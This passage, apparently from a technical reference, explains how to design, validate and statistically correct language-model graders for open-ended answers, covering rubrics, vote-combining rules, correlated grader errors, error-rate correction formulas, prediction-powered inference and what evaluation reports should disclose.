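**Graded examples** are another way to show the grader what counts. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), a study of a bioinformatics course, six models graded more strictly when given only a rubric than when also given answers that teaching assistants had graded. But examples are less likely to cover the range of good answers to an open-ended question, and the paper calls a rubric essential for such questions. For the commuting request, the most useful examples would be accepted answers that don't mention the cast and a rejected one such as D, which lists every transport option.

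Giving the grader extra material does not always make much difference. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about detective cases, compared five set-ups for grading answers from 0 to 3, including one with a rubric written by a model. Exact agreement with people ranged only from 85.2% to 87.4%, while people agreed with one another 88.6% of the time.

**The whole conversation** matters when credit depends on who introduced an idea. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes an exam in which one model interviews a student by text chat and a second, hidden model grades. After each message, the grader rereads the full conversation and updates its verdicts. A student who volunteers a point gets full credit, and one who needs a specific question gets partial credit. A grader that saw only the student's last message could not tell these cases apart.

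A memory test has a similar problem. If the user says "I'm still in this cast" just before asking about the meeting, a taxi recommendation is good advice but not evidence of long-term memory. The grader, or the developer who selects the requests, needs the current conversation to detect this. The grader does not need the whole chat history if the developer supplies the relevant facts from it.

Challen and Zilles also show why developers should recheck a grader after editing its prompt. They tested their system on simulated students whose correct grades they knew. When they revised the prompts during the semester, the system misgraded some of the weaker simulated students, and they caught the mistake before using the new version.

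### One call or several

The grader can apply the whole rubric in one call to the model or use a separate call for each criterion. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, compared five designs:

- **Single rubric:** one call with the experts' rubric.
- **List of items:** a separate yes-or-no call for each item that the answer should contain.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model breaks the rubric into smaller criteria, and an algorithm sets their weights.
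- **Metaprompting:** a model rewrites the rubric in more detail before grading begins.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on artificial examples.

The designs were tested on school essays, biology answers, records of AI agents ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests. Not every design suited every task. The single rubric had the lowest or joint-lowest error in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task (own calculation).

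The report's headline improvement of 9 to 25 percentage points is over weaker grading models, not over the other four designs. The differences between designs were often smaller. On essays, for example, GPT-4.1's error was 13.4% of the scale with the single rubric, 13.1% with metaprompting and 13.6% with decomposition. On harmful requests, the corresponding errors were much further apart, at 9.8%, 43.6% and 23.5%.

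The biology answers are the closest to this reference's subject, because experts had graded them against lists of up to 22 items. Here the better design depended on the model:

| Grader | Error with a single rubric | Error with a call for each item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |

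Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle with many criteria at once, but most of the differences are within the margin of error because there were only 48 answers. All five models are also now old.

A newer comparison, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), also found no strong reason to grade each criterion in a separate call. It tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both ways on nine sets of human judgements. The choice did not change the paper's main conclusions, and grading the whole rubric in one call cost 18% to 45% less (own calculation). A single call that returns a separate verdict for each criterion is therefore a reasonable starting point, but separate calls are worth trying with a small model or a long list of criteria.

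### Rules for combining verdicts

Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, offers several ways to combine graders. A criterion can count as met if most graders say so, if all of them do, or if any one does. It also offers a weighted vote. Suppose three graders each reject 20% of good answers and accept 10% of bad ones, and their errors are independent (own calculation):

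| Rule for accepting | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One grader alone | 20% | 10% |
| At least two of three | 10% | 3% |
| Any one of three | 1% | 27% |
| All three | 49% | 0.1% |

Accepting an answer on any one vote nearly eliminates false negatives but almost triples false positives. It suits a grader that makes very few false positives, as Chao and colleagues' grader seemed to on planning questions. But if that grader actually accepted 9% of bad answers, about the highest rate their small sample allows, accepting on any one of three independent votes would let through about 25% of them (own calculation). Jain and colleagues used the opposite remedy, a minority veto, which suits graders that accept too many answers.

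**Taking the higher of two scores** is the same idea applied to points. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) graded calculus quizzes with two rubrics in separate calls and gave the student the higher score. The fixed rubric gave points for particular steps and checked for common errors. The flexible one allowed for unusual methods and gave credit for partly correct work.

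On two quizzes in each of two courses, this rule came closer to the teaching assistants' marks than either rubric alone. The researchers had chosen these quizzes because their problems could be solved in more ways. The flexible rubric sometimes gave the lower of the two scores when individual steps looked correct but did not fit together.

Taking the higher of the two rubrics' scores raises scores even when neither rubric is too strict. If both scores are correct on average and have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the higher score will be about 0.56 points too high on average (own calculation). The rule therefore helps only if the separate scores tend to be too low.

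For the commuting request, a fixed rubric might list a taxi, a ride-hailing app and a lift, while a flexible one allows any suitable way to travel. An answer that proposes a hired car with a driver would pass on the flexible rubric. D must still fail on both rubrics, since one mistaken pass is enough to accept it.

**A strict check can be followed by a lenient one** for the answers that fail. Zheng and Hsu's *Grading the Grader* (2026) tested this on 153 data-analysis tasks with single-number answers. A program first looked for a number close to the correct one. For every task that failed this check, GPT-4o-mini then read the full output and decided what answer the system had intended. A task passed if either check accepted it.

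| Method | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Program that reads the last number | 19 of 72 (26%) | 0 of 81 |
| Program that searches for the relevant passage | 62 of 72 (86%) | 0 of 81 |
| The same program, then the language model | 70 of 72 (97%) | 0 of 81 |

Most of the improvement came from finding the answer more reliably, before the language model was involved. If the system under test had not stated its answer clearly, it received a follow-up message requesting a single number. Without these messages, even the two-step method would have accepted only 25 of the 72 correct answers.

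These results are probably better than the method would achieve on advice, because a lenient grader can excuse real faults in a plan but not a number that is off by more than 3%. One person also assigned all the human labels, after seeing the automatic grades during a first pass. The two-check structure still applies to advice. A first check could accept answers that name a listed option, such as a taxi, and recommend nothing else, and a second could judge the rest by outcome. As with TinyV in mathematics, the second check can correct false negatives but cannot catch a bad answer that the first check accepted.

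### Why a majority vote does not remove a shared error

The calculations above assume that graders make mistakes independently. If all three graders read a vague criterion as requiring a mention of the cast, all three will reject "Take a taxi", and voting won't correct the error.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly errors repeat when the same model votes several times. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately difficult pairs of answers, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. To predict how well a vote will do, they assume that each item has its own probability *q* of a correct verdict:

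$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

where *p* is the accuracy of a single vote and *ρ* is the correlation. When *ρ* is near 0, every item has about the same chance of a correct verdict, so votes can correct one another. When *ρ* is near 1, the grader gets each item right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. On LLMBar, predictions from this formula were typically within 1 percentage point of the observed accuracy, while those that assumed independence were off by about 8.

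Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 20% of good answers. A majority of five votes would reject only 6% if the errors were independent, but 19% if they had a correlation of 0.7 (own calculation).

In the paper's example, going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model from 46.3% to 48.2%. This is a poor illustration of a lost benefit, because a single vote was right less than half the time, so five independent votes would have lowered accuracy to about 43% (own calculation). The measured correlations are better evidence.

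Using different models helps less than one might expect. Yang, Hou and Yang found that mixed groups also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three ordinary language models with Jev, a cheap model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and writes no explanation. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors on criteria with several levels, the language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been about 50%.

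The graders also tended to err in the same direction. On six of the seven sets with such criteria, Jev and all three language models gave lower scores on average than people did. Taking the median of their verdicts was never significantly more accurate than using the best single grader.

Some of these repeated errors may be reasonable verdicts on disputed items. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. Errors also overlap less on some tasks, as Peng and colleagues found for research reports and coding. A developer should therefore measure how often graders make the same mistakes on the task before paying for several of them.

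### Sending cases to a person

A person can settle the cases that are difficult for graders, but the rule for choosing those cases determines which errors the person sees. Yu and colleagues ran one grader three times on difficult problems and flagged a solution for review if exactly one run gave full credit. This rule catches some false negatives but misses any correct solution that all three runs mark down.

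Sending disagreements between two graders to a human reviewer has the same weakness. Suppose each grader rejects 20% of good answers. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of good answers and both wrongly reject only 4%. If each repeats 90% of the other's wrong rejections, they disagree on 4% and both wrongly reject 18%, so most of the false negatives never reach the reviewer (own calculation).

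The grader's stated confidence only partly indicates which verdicts are wrong. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, Jev's errors were more common among its less confident verdicts on six of the seven sets with several levels. But the errors other models repeated most often were its confident ones. Sending only uncertain verdicts to a stronger model saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, even with the most favourable threshold. The reviewer should therefore also see a random sample of confident rejections.

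A "cannot tell" verdict gives the grader an alternative to failing answers it is unsure about. If the developer counts these answers as failures, the false negatives return, and if the developer leaves them out, the score covers only the easy cases. A person should grade them instead, and should read each answer in full. In Zheng and Hsu's study, judgements from excerpts of up to 100 characters matched the final label on only 89% of tasks.

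### A draft instruction for the commuting example

This draft is for the first criterion of the rewritten rubric, which is that every recommended way of travelling must get someone in a leg cast to the office on time. The grader also receives the request, the criterion's notes and the relevant facts about the user.

> 1. Quote what the answer recommends the user do. If it lists several options, quote every option it does not rule out. If it recommends nothing, write "none".
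> 2. Check each quoted option against the facts and the notes. You may use everyday knowledge, such as that a taxi passenger does not have to pedal.
> 3. Return "met" if every option fits the facts. Return "not met" if any option conflicts with them or if there is no recommendation. Return "cannot tell" if the facts do not settle the question, and say what is missing.
>
> Judge only whether the answer meets the criterion. The answer does not have to mention the facts, explain its reasoning or use particular words unless the criterion requires it.

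When the draft is applied by hand, answers A and B pass because a taxi suits someone in a cast. C fails because it recommends cycling, and D fails because it includes cycling among its options. An answer that suggests joining the meeting by video should get "cannot tell", since the facts do not establish whether the user has to be there in person.

The draft contains no general instruction to be strict or lenient. It requires a quotation so that the grader bases its verdict on the recommendation and a reviewer can check the verdict. The "cannot tell" verdicts go to a person, and a program adds up the points.

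The draft is untested. The grader may still look for a mention of the cast, as Chao and colleagues' grader may have done despite being told to ignore surface wording. It could also misgrade conditional advice. "Cycle if your leg feels up to it, otherwise take a taxi" should fail under the draft because it leaves cycling open, but a lenient grader might quote only the taxi option and pass the answer.

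## Measuring the errors and correcting the scores

A developer who knows a grader's error rates can estimate the score people would have given. Measuring those rates requires a validation study, in which people judge a sample of the answers the grader judged.

### Designing the study

1. **Draw answers at random from every system and every type of task.** Chao and colleagues checked answers from only two of the 15 systems they scored, so the grader's error rates on the other 13 are unknown.
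2. **Include answers that the grader rejected.** A check of accepted answers can find false positives but no false negatives.
3. **Hide the grader's verdicts and the systems' names.** Hu and colleagues showed annotators the three systems' replies in random order under anonymous labels.
4. **Have at least three people judge each answer independently.** Their disagreements show how much the result depends on who judges.
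5. **Ask two questions.** Raters first say whether the answer is acceptable, before they see the rubric, and then whether it meets each criterion. Suppose people accept 60 answers, find that 50 of these pass the rubric, and the grader passes 42 of the 50. The rubric then accounts for 10 wrong rejections and the grader for 8, so a better grading prompt could rescue at most 8.
6. **Label enough acceptable answers.** The false negative rate depends only on the answers that people accept. If the rate is about 17%, measuring it to within 10 percentage points takes about 53 accepted answers, and measuring it to within 5 points takes about 213 (own calculation). If people accept half of all answers, they have to judge twice as many.

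### Sampling by the grader's verdict

Some researchers sample an equal number of answers for each of the grader's verdicts. This guarantees enough rejected answers, but the raw counts then give misleading error rates.

*PACE* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) tested whether assistants notice that a request conflicts with stored facts about the user. For example, a user might ask for a seafood restaurant to visit with a friend who has a shellfish allergy. GPT-5.4-mini compared each answer with a reference explanation and gave one of three verdicts: "pass" for the right decision with the right reasons, "wrong" for the right decision with incomplete or irrelevant reasons, and "fail" for the wrong decision. For each verdict, the researchers sampled 200 answers from one system, and three crowd workers per answer judged whether the verdict was correct.

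| Grader's verdict | Share of all the system's answers | Verdicts that people called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 68.8% | 97.0% |
| Wrong | 7.6% | 90.5% |
| Fail | 23.6% | 93.0% |

The last column gives the reliability of each verdict, such as how likely a "fail" is to be right. The false negative rate is how often the grader rejects an answer that people accept. To calculate it, each row must be weighted by its share of all answers. In the table below, only "pass" counts as acceptance, and people who disputed a "wrong" or "fail" are assumed to have preferred "pass" (own calculation).

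| Measure | From the raw counts | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 14.5% | 3.4% |
| False positive rate | 1.6% | 6.7% |
| Agreement | 93.5% | 95.6% |

The raw counts make the grader look far too strict because it rejected two-thirds of the sampled answers but less than a third of all answers. After reweighting, wrong rejections make up about 2.4% of all answers and wrong acceptances about 2.1% (own calculation), so the two nearly cancel out.

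These figures are still approximate. Some crowd workers who disputed a "wrong" verdict may have preferred "fail", so 3.4% is an upper estimate. The researchers also balanced each group of 200 between requests that conflicted with the user's facts and requests that did not, although conflicting requests produced about 83% of all "fail" verdicts (own calculation). Fully reweighting the figures would require the agreement rate for each kind of request. The crowd workers saw the verdict they were checking, which may have nudged them towards agreeing.

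Kim and colleagues also had a second grader, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judge the same answers. It gave "fail" to almost exactly the same share of them as GPT-5.4-mini did. But on conflicting requests, it gave "wrong" to 16.3% of answers, compared with GPT-5.4-mini's 7.9%. The two graders' overall results therefore matched on decisions but not on reasons. A score that requires the right reasons can depend heavily on the choice of grader even when a score based on decisions does not.

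### How the choice of raters moves the result

Hu and colleagues excluded one annotator for reading the guidelines too strictly. This annotator, one of the paper's authors, had rejected 24% of the benchmark's items. The final three annotators were another author and two people from the company that supplied the data. Removing the strictest annotator can make the grader look stricter by comparison, even when there is a good reason for the removal.

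An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A grader accepts 50 of 100 answers.

| Raters | Answers they accept | Of these, grader rejects | Answers they reject | Of these, grader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 | 10 (17%) | 40 | 0 |
| Strict | 50 | 4 (8%) | 50 | 4 (8%) |

The ordinary raters would conclude that the grader is too strict, while the strict raters would conclude that it is balanced. The group-chat study provides weak evidence of the same effect. The grader agreed with the strictest of the three remaining annotators on 91.5% of verdicts, and with the majority on 89.3%.

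The choice of raters depends on what the score should predict. They should resemble users if it should predict whether users will be satisfied, and be professionals if it should predict whether a professional would approve a plan. A developer can reduce accidental differences between raters by having them practise on a separate batch and discuss it before the study begins. The developer should decide whether to exclude a rater before anyone compares that rater's labels with the grader's, and should report the result with and without those labels.

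### Checking the direction of the errors

High agreement can hide a one-sided error, as it did in the group-chat study. Counting the disagreements in each direction is a simple check. If the grader's errors did not affect the average score, wrong rejections and wrong acceptances would be about equally common.

Chao and colleagues found eight wrong rejections and two wrong acceptances. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so the overall result is only weak evidence of bias. On planning questions, all seven errors were wrong rejections. A fair coin would land the same way seven times in a row only 1.6% of the time. In the group-chat study, about 118 of 123 disagreements lowered the score, which chance cannot plausibly explain (own calculations).

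### Putting an interval on an error rate

The 17% false negative rate on planning questions comes from 7 wrong rejections among 42 accepted answers. The Wilson interval is a good way to express the uncertainty in a rate based on so few cases:

$$\frac{\hat{f} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{f}(1-\hat{f})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *f̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of accepted answers, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *f̂* = 7/42 = 16.7% and *n* = 42, the Wilson interval runs from 8.3% to 30.6%. The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 5.4% to 27.9%. That formula fails when there are no errors. For the 38 planning answers that people rejected, none of which the grader accepted, it gives 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 9.2%.

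Both formulas assume independent verdicts, but verdicts on several criteria for the same answer are usually correlated. Each of the 60 requests in the group-chat study contributed about 19 verdicts. If verdicts on the same request had a correlation of only 0.1, the correct interval would be about 1.7 times as wide as the one the formula gives (own calculation). The usual remedy is to resample whole requests, with all their verdicts, and measure how much the result varies.

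In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on students' chemistry answers, giving the grader five graded examples raised its accuracy on 819 verdicts from 78.0% to 80.7%, with 54 verdicts improving and 32 getting worse. The improvement would be statistically significant if these 86 changes were treated as independent (own calculation). Because each student's answer contributed several verdicts, Rao and Callison-Burch decline to run a test that assumes independence and present the gain as descriptive only.

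### Deriving the correction

Let *θ* be the share of a system's answers that people would accept, *r* the grader's recall and *s* its specificity. The grader accepts a share *r* of the good answers and a share 1 − *s* of the bad ones, so the share it accepts overall is

$$p = \theta r + (1-\theta)(1-s)$$

Solving for *θ* gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + s - 1}{r + s - 1}$$

In the first section's example of 100 answers, the grader accepted 52%, with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The formula gives (0.52 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.42/0.70 = 60%, the share that people accepted.

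Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. They show that the same grader can make weak systems look better than they are and strong systems look worse. The turning point is at

$$\theta = \frac{1-s}{(1-s)+(1-r)}$$

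With the error rates above, the two kinds of error cancel out when the true success rate is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or about 33%. A system that succeeds 20% of the time gets a score of 24%, which is too high, while one that succeeds 90% of the time gets 73%, which is too low. Unless a grader makes almost no false positives, a developer therefore needs to know roughly how good the systems are before calling its scores conservative.

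The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong. It also corrects only the errors that the human labels capture. If raters judged whether each answer met the rubric, the correction covers the grader's mistakes in applying the rubric but not errors in the rubric itself. Covering both requires raters to judge whether each answer was acceptable.

The denominator, *r* + *s* − 1, measures how well the grader separates good answers from bad. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often. Dividing by it enlarges any error in *p*. For the planning grader of Chao and colleagues, the denominator is 0.83, so an error in *p* grows by a fifth. A typical grader in the study of programming feedback accepted 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback, which gives a denominator of 0.21. An error of 2 points in its raw score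 would become one of nearly 10 points (own calculation).

### Corrected scores for memory and planning

The correction matters for the gap that STALE found between recognising a changed fact and acting on it in a plan. The table applies the formula from Lee and colleagues, given below, to cases where the old and new facts concern the same thing, using the error rates for each question type. The intervals allow for the limited number of test questions and human labels (own calculation).

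| Model and question type | Grader's score | Corrected score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct | 92% | 92% | 87–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, planning | 71% | 85% | 73–100% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, direct | 76% | 75% | 68–83% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, planning | 39% | 47% | 36–58% |

Correcting the scores shrinks the gap between knowing and acting from 21 points to about 7 for Gemini, but only from 37 to about 28 for Qwen. The correction adds more points to a high planning score than to a low one, because a better system has more good answers that the grader can wrongly reject.

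The interval for Gemini's corrected gap runs from about −9 to 22 points, so the data no longer establish that Gemini has a gap, but one as large as the original is still possible. Qwen's interval runs from about 15 to 42 points, so its gap is real if the error rates apply to Qwen. Both intervals treat the scores on the two question types as independent, which is a simplification because both types use the same cases.

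The variance behind the intervals is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\frac{s(1-s)}{m_0} + \theta^2\frac{r(1-r)}{m_1}}{(r+s-1)^2}$$

where *n* is the number of test answers, *m*₁ the number of labelled answers that people accepted and *m*₀ the number that they rejected. Lee and colleagues also adjust the estimates slightly for small samples. For Gemini's planning score, the last term in the numerator is the largest, so the uncertainty comes mainly from having only 42 accepted answers. Testing Gemini on thousands more questions would barely narrow the interval unless people also labelled more answers.

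**Pooled error rates may not fit each model.** The correction above uses rates that combine answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The published agreement and kappa for each model imply that, across all three question types, the grader wrongly rejected 3 of Gemini's 82 acceptable answers (4%) and 5 of GPT-5.4's 25 (20%) (own calculation). The difference is partly because a larger share of GPT-5.4's acceptable answers were to planning questions. But at least four of the seven wrong rejections on planning questions were of GPT-5.4's answers.

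Judging by the benchmark scores, Gemini probably wrote about 26 of the 35 planning answers that the grader accepted in the human check. If the grader wrongly rejected two or three of Gemini's planning answers, its false negative rate on them would be roughly 7–10%, and Gemini's corrected planning score would be 76–79%. The gap between knowing and acting would then be about 13 to 15 points instead of 7. For GPT-5.4's planning answers, the false negative rate would be 31–36%, which would raise the model's planning score from 29% to 42–45%, compared with only 35% using the pooled rate (own calculation).

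No such estimate is possible for Qwen because nobody labelled its answers. The pooled rates also combine both kinds of conflict, but only three of the grader's eight wrong rejections concerned the kind in the table, so the true correction may be smaller for every model.

### When correction is worth the labels

People could also score a system directly by judging a random sample of its answers. Lee and colleagues compare this with using the same number of human labels to correct a grader's scores. If the grader's recall and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the corrected score to be more precise than direct human scoring, even with unlimited grader verdicts. None of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

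Given the STALE planning grader's error rates, correcting its scores is more precise than direct scoring only for systems whose true success rate is below 80% (own calculation). Correction would therefore suit Qwen. For Gemini, whose corrected score is 85%, having people judge a fresh sample of its answers would probably be more informative.

A developer who does use the correction can choose which answers to label. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, with about ten acceptable and ten unacceptable answers, followed by a split of roughly

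$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-s}{1-r}}$$

If a grader accepts half of all answers, rejects 17% of acceptable ones and accepts 2% of unacceptable ones, the study needs about three acceptable answers for every unacceptable one (own calculation). Raters must judge an answer to learn whether it is acceptable, so a developer can only approximate this ratio.

### Effects on rankings

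Suppose two systems both succeed 60% of the time, and the grader never accepts a bad answer. If it rejects 5% of the first system's good answers and 25% of the second's, they score 57% and 45%. This could happen if the first system explains its advice at length and the second gives short answers such as "Take a taxi". A reader comparing the scores would wrongly conclude that the first system succeeds more often.

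Correcting both scores with an average false negative rate of 15% raises them to 67% and 53%, which widens the gap from 12 points to 14. The scores only come out at the right answer, 60% for both, if each is corrected with its own error rate (own calculation).

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this in real data. The study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, so the true difference was available. With Mistral Large as the grader, the estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points were:

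| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Grader's raw scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was better, but the raw scores put it well behind, and the shared correction put it much further behind. With the shared correction, the 95% interval for Gemma's lead ran from −49 to −19, so the wrong result looked certain. Using separate error rates avoided that false certainty, but the interval, −64 to +53, was too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference, explained below, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval of 6 to 24 excluded the true value.

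The grader was very poor in this case, with an *r* + *s* − 1 of 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Fiedler recommends checking both values before sharing error rates between systems, and distrusting the comparison if they clearly differ. This check is necessary but not sufficient, because in mathematics the two values did not differ significantly, yet the shared correction still put Qwen clearly ahead when the models were practically tied.

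**A large bias can also leave rankings unchanged.** In the group-chat study, the grader's mean score was 0.13 too low, but the three systems that people checked stayed in the same order. The closest two would swap only if the bias differed between them by about 0.07. A difference of 0.004 would swap GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Adding 0.13 to every score would not settle the order of those two, because it raises all the scores equally.

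Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with research assistants, scored on 65 questions against 931 criteria:

| Grader | Gemini Deep Research | OpenAI Deep Research | Is the difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.692 | 0.620 | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.810 | 0.771 | No (p = 0.219) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (from the original benchmark paper) | 0.693 | 0.703 | Not reported |

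All three graders put a third system, Grok 3 DeepSearch, last. The order of the top two depends on the grader, and without human labels there is no way to tell which grader is right. On Chatbot Arena, where human votes are available, Lee and colleagues found that raw verdicts can put models in the wrong order and that correcting the scores improves the ranking when this happens.

### Prediction-powered inference

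Human labels from a small sample give an unbiased but imprecise score. A grader's verdicts on a large set give a precise but biased one, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains. Prediction-powered inference combines them. It starts from the human score on the labelled sample and uses the grader to adjust for the luck of the draw:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(p_{all} - p_{lab})$$

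*Ȳ* is the share of labelled answers that people accept, *p*<sub>lab</sub> is the share of those answers that the grader accepts, and *p*<sub>all</sub> is the share of answers in the large set that the grader accepts.

Suppose people accept 60 of 100 labelled answers and the grader accepts 50 of the same 100. On 1,000 further answers from the same system, the grader accepts 52%. The labelled answers were apparently a little worse than average, so the estimate should be slightly above 60%. With *λ* = 1, it is 60% + (52% − 50%) = 62%.

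A refined version called PPI++ chooses *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the grader's verdicts are useless, *λ* is 0 and the estimate uses only the human labels. If the grader has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%, *λ* is about 0.6 and the estimate is 61%. The 100 human labels are then about as informative as 175 would be without the grader (own calculation), so the grader reduces the human labelling needed but does not replace it.

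The method allows the grader's error rates to differ between systems, because each system has its own labelled sample. It also works with weighted rubric scores, which the correction formula for yes-or-no verdicts does not handle. For these scores, the developer replaces the shares with average scores from people and from the grader.

The two methods rely on different assumptions, and the choice depends on where the labels come from:

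- **Fresh labels for each system.** If people label a random sample of each system's current answers, prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice. In Fiedler's simulations, it stayed reliable as the grader got worse, while the correction with shared error rates did not.
- **Old labels for the same kind of answers.** Suppose people labelled answers last year, when the system succeeded less often. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is then biased, because the share of good answers has changed. The correction formula still works, provided that recall and specificity have stayed the same. A new version that gives shorter answers could break that condition.
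- **No labels for this system.** The only option is to borrow another system's error rates. As the example from MMLU-Pro shows, the corrected comparison can then be worse than the raw one.

The usual intervals also assume that the developer chose which answers to label without looking at earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most such work makes this assumption, although some recent methods relax it. A developer who keeps labelling until one system pulls ahead needs either one of those methods or a sample fixed in advance.

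### What to disclose

Fiedler proposes a checklist for reports that rely on model graders. The items are whether the scores are raw or corrected, how the researchers corrected them, whether systems share error rates, what the intervals cover, and how well the grader separates good answers from bad. The list below combines these points with others that matter for open-ended tasks.

- **The score.** State what it is meant to measure, such as good advice or the use of a remembered fact. Give the raw score even if the main result is corrected.
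- **The grader.** Publish the model's exact version, the full prompt, the rubric, the pass mark and the rule for combining verdicts.
- **The sample.** Say how the researchers chose the answers for human checking and which systems and task types they came from. If they sampled by verdict, give each verdict's share of all answers so that readers can reweight the results.
- **The raters.** Say how many there were, what expertise they had, what they saw and which question they answered. Report how often they agreed and the effect of any exclusions.
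- **The errors.** Give the four counts of true and false positives and negatives for each system and task type. Say which verdict counts as positive, and keep penalty criteria separate.
- **The uncertainty.** Say which sources of variation the intervals include. Systems can answer differently when asked again, for example. When Chao and colleagues put the same 20 planning questions to Qwen3.5-9B five times, its score had a standard deviation of 4.5 to 5.7 points, depending on the kind of conflict.
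- **The claim.** If the grader separates good answers from bad poorly, or its error rates differ between systems, make a weaker claim. Do not choose the correction that gives the most favourable result.

Much of this fits into a few sentences. A disclosure for Gemini's planning score might read:

The grader accepted 71% of 200 planning answers. Corrected for the grader's measured errors, the estimated share that meets the rubric is 85% (95% interval 73% to 100%). The error rates come from 80 planning answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and the grader was probably less strict with Gemini's, so 85% may be too high. Raters applied the same rubric as the grader, so the correction does not account for good answers that the rubric itself rejects.
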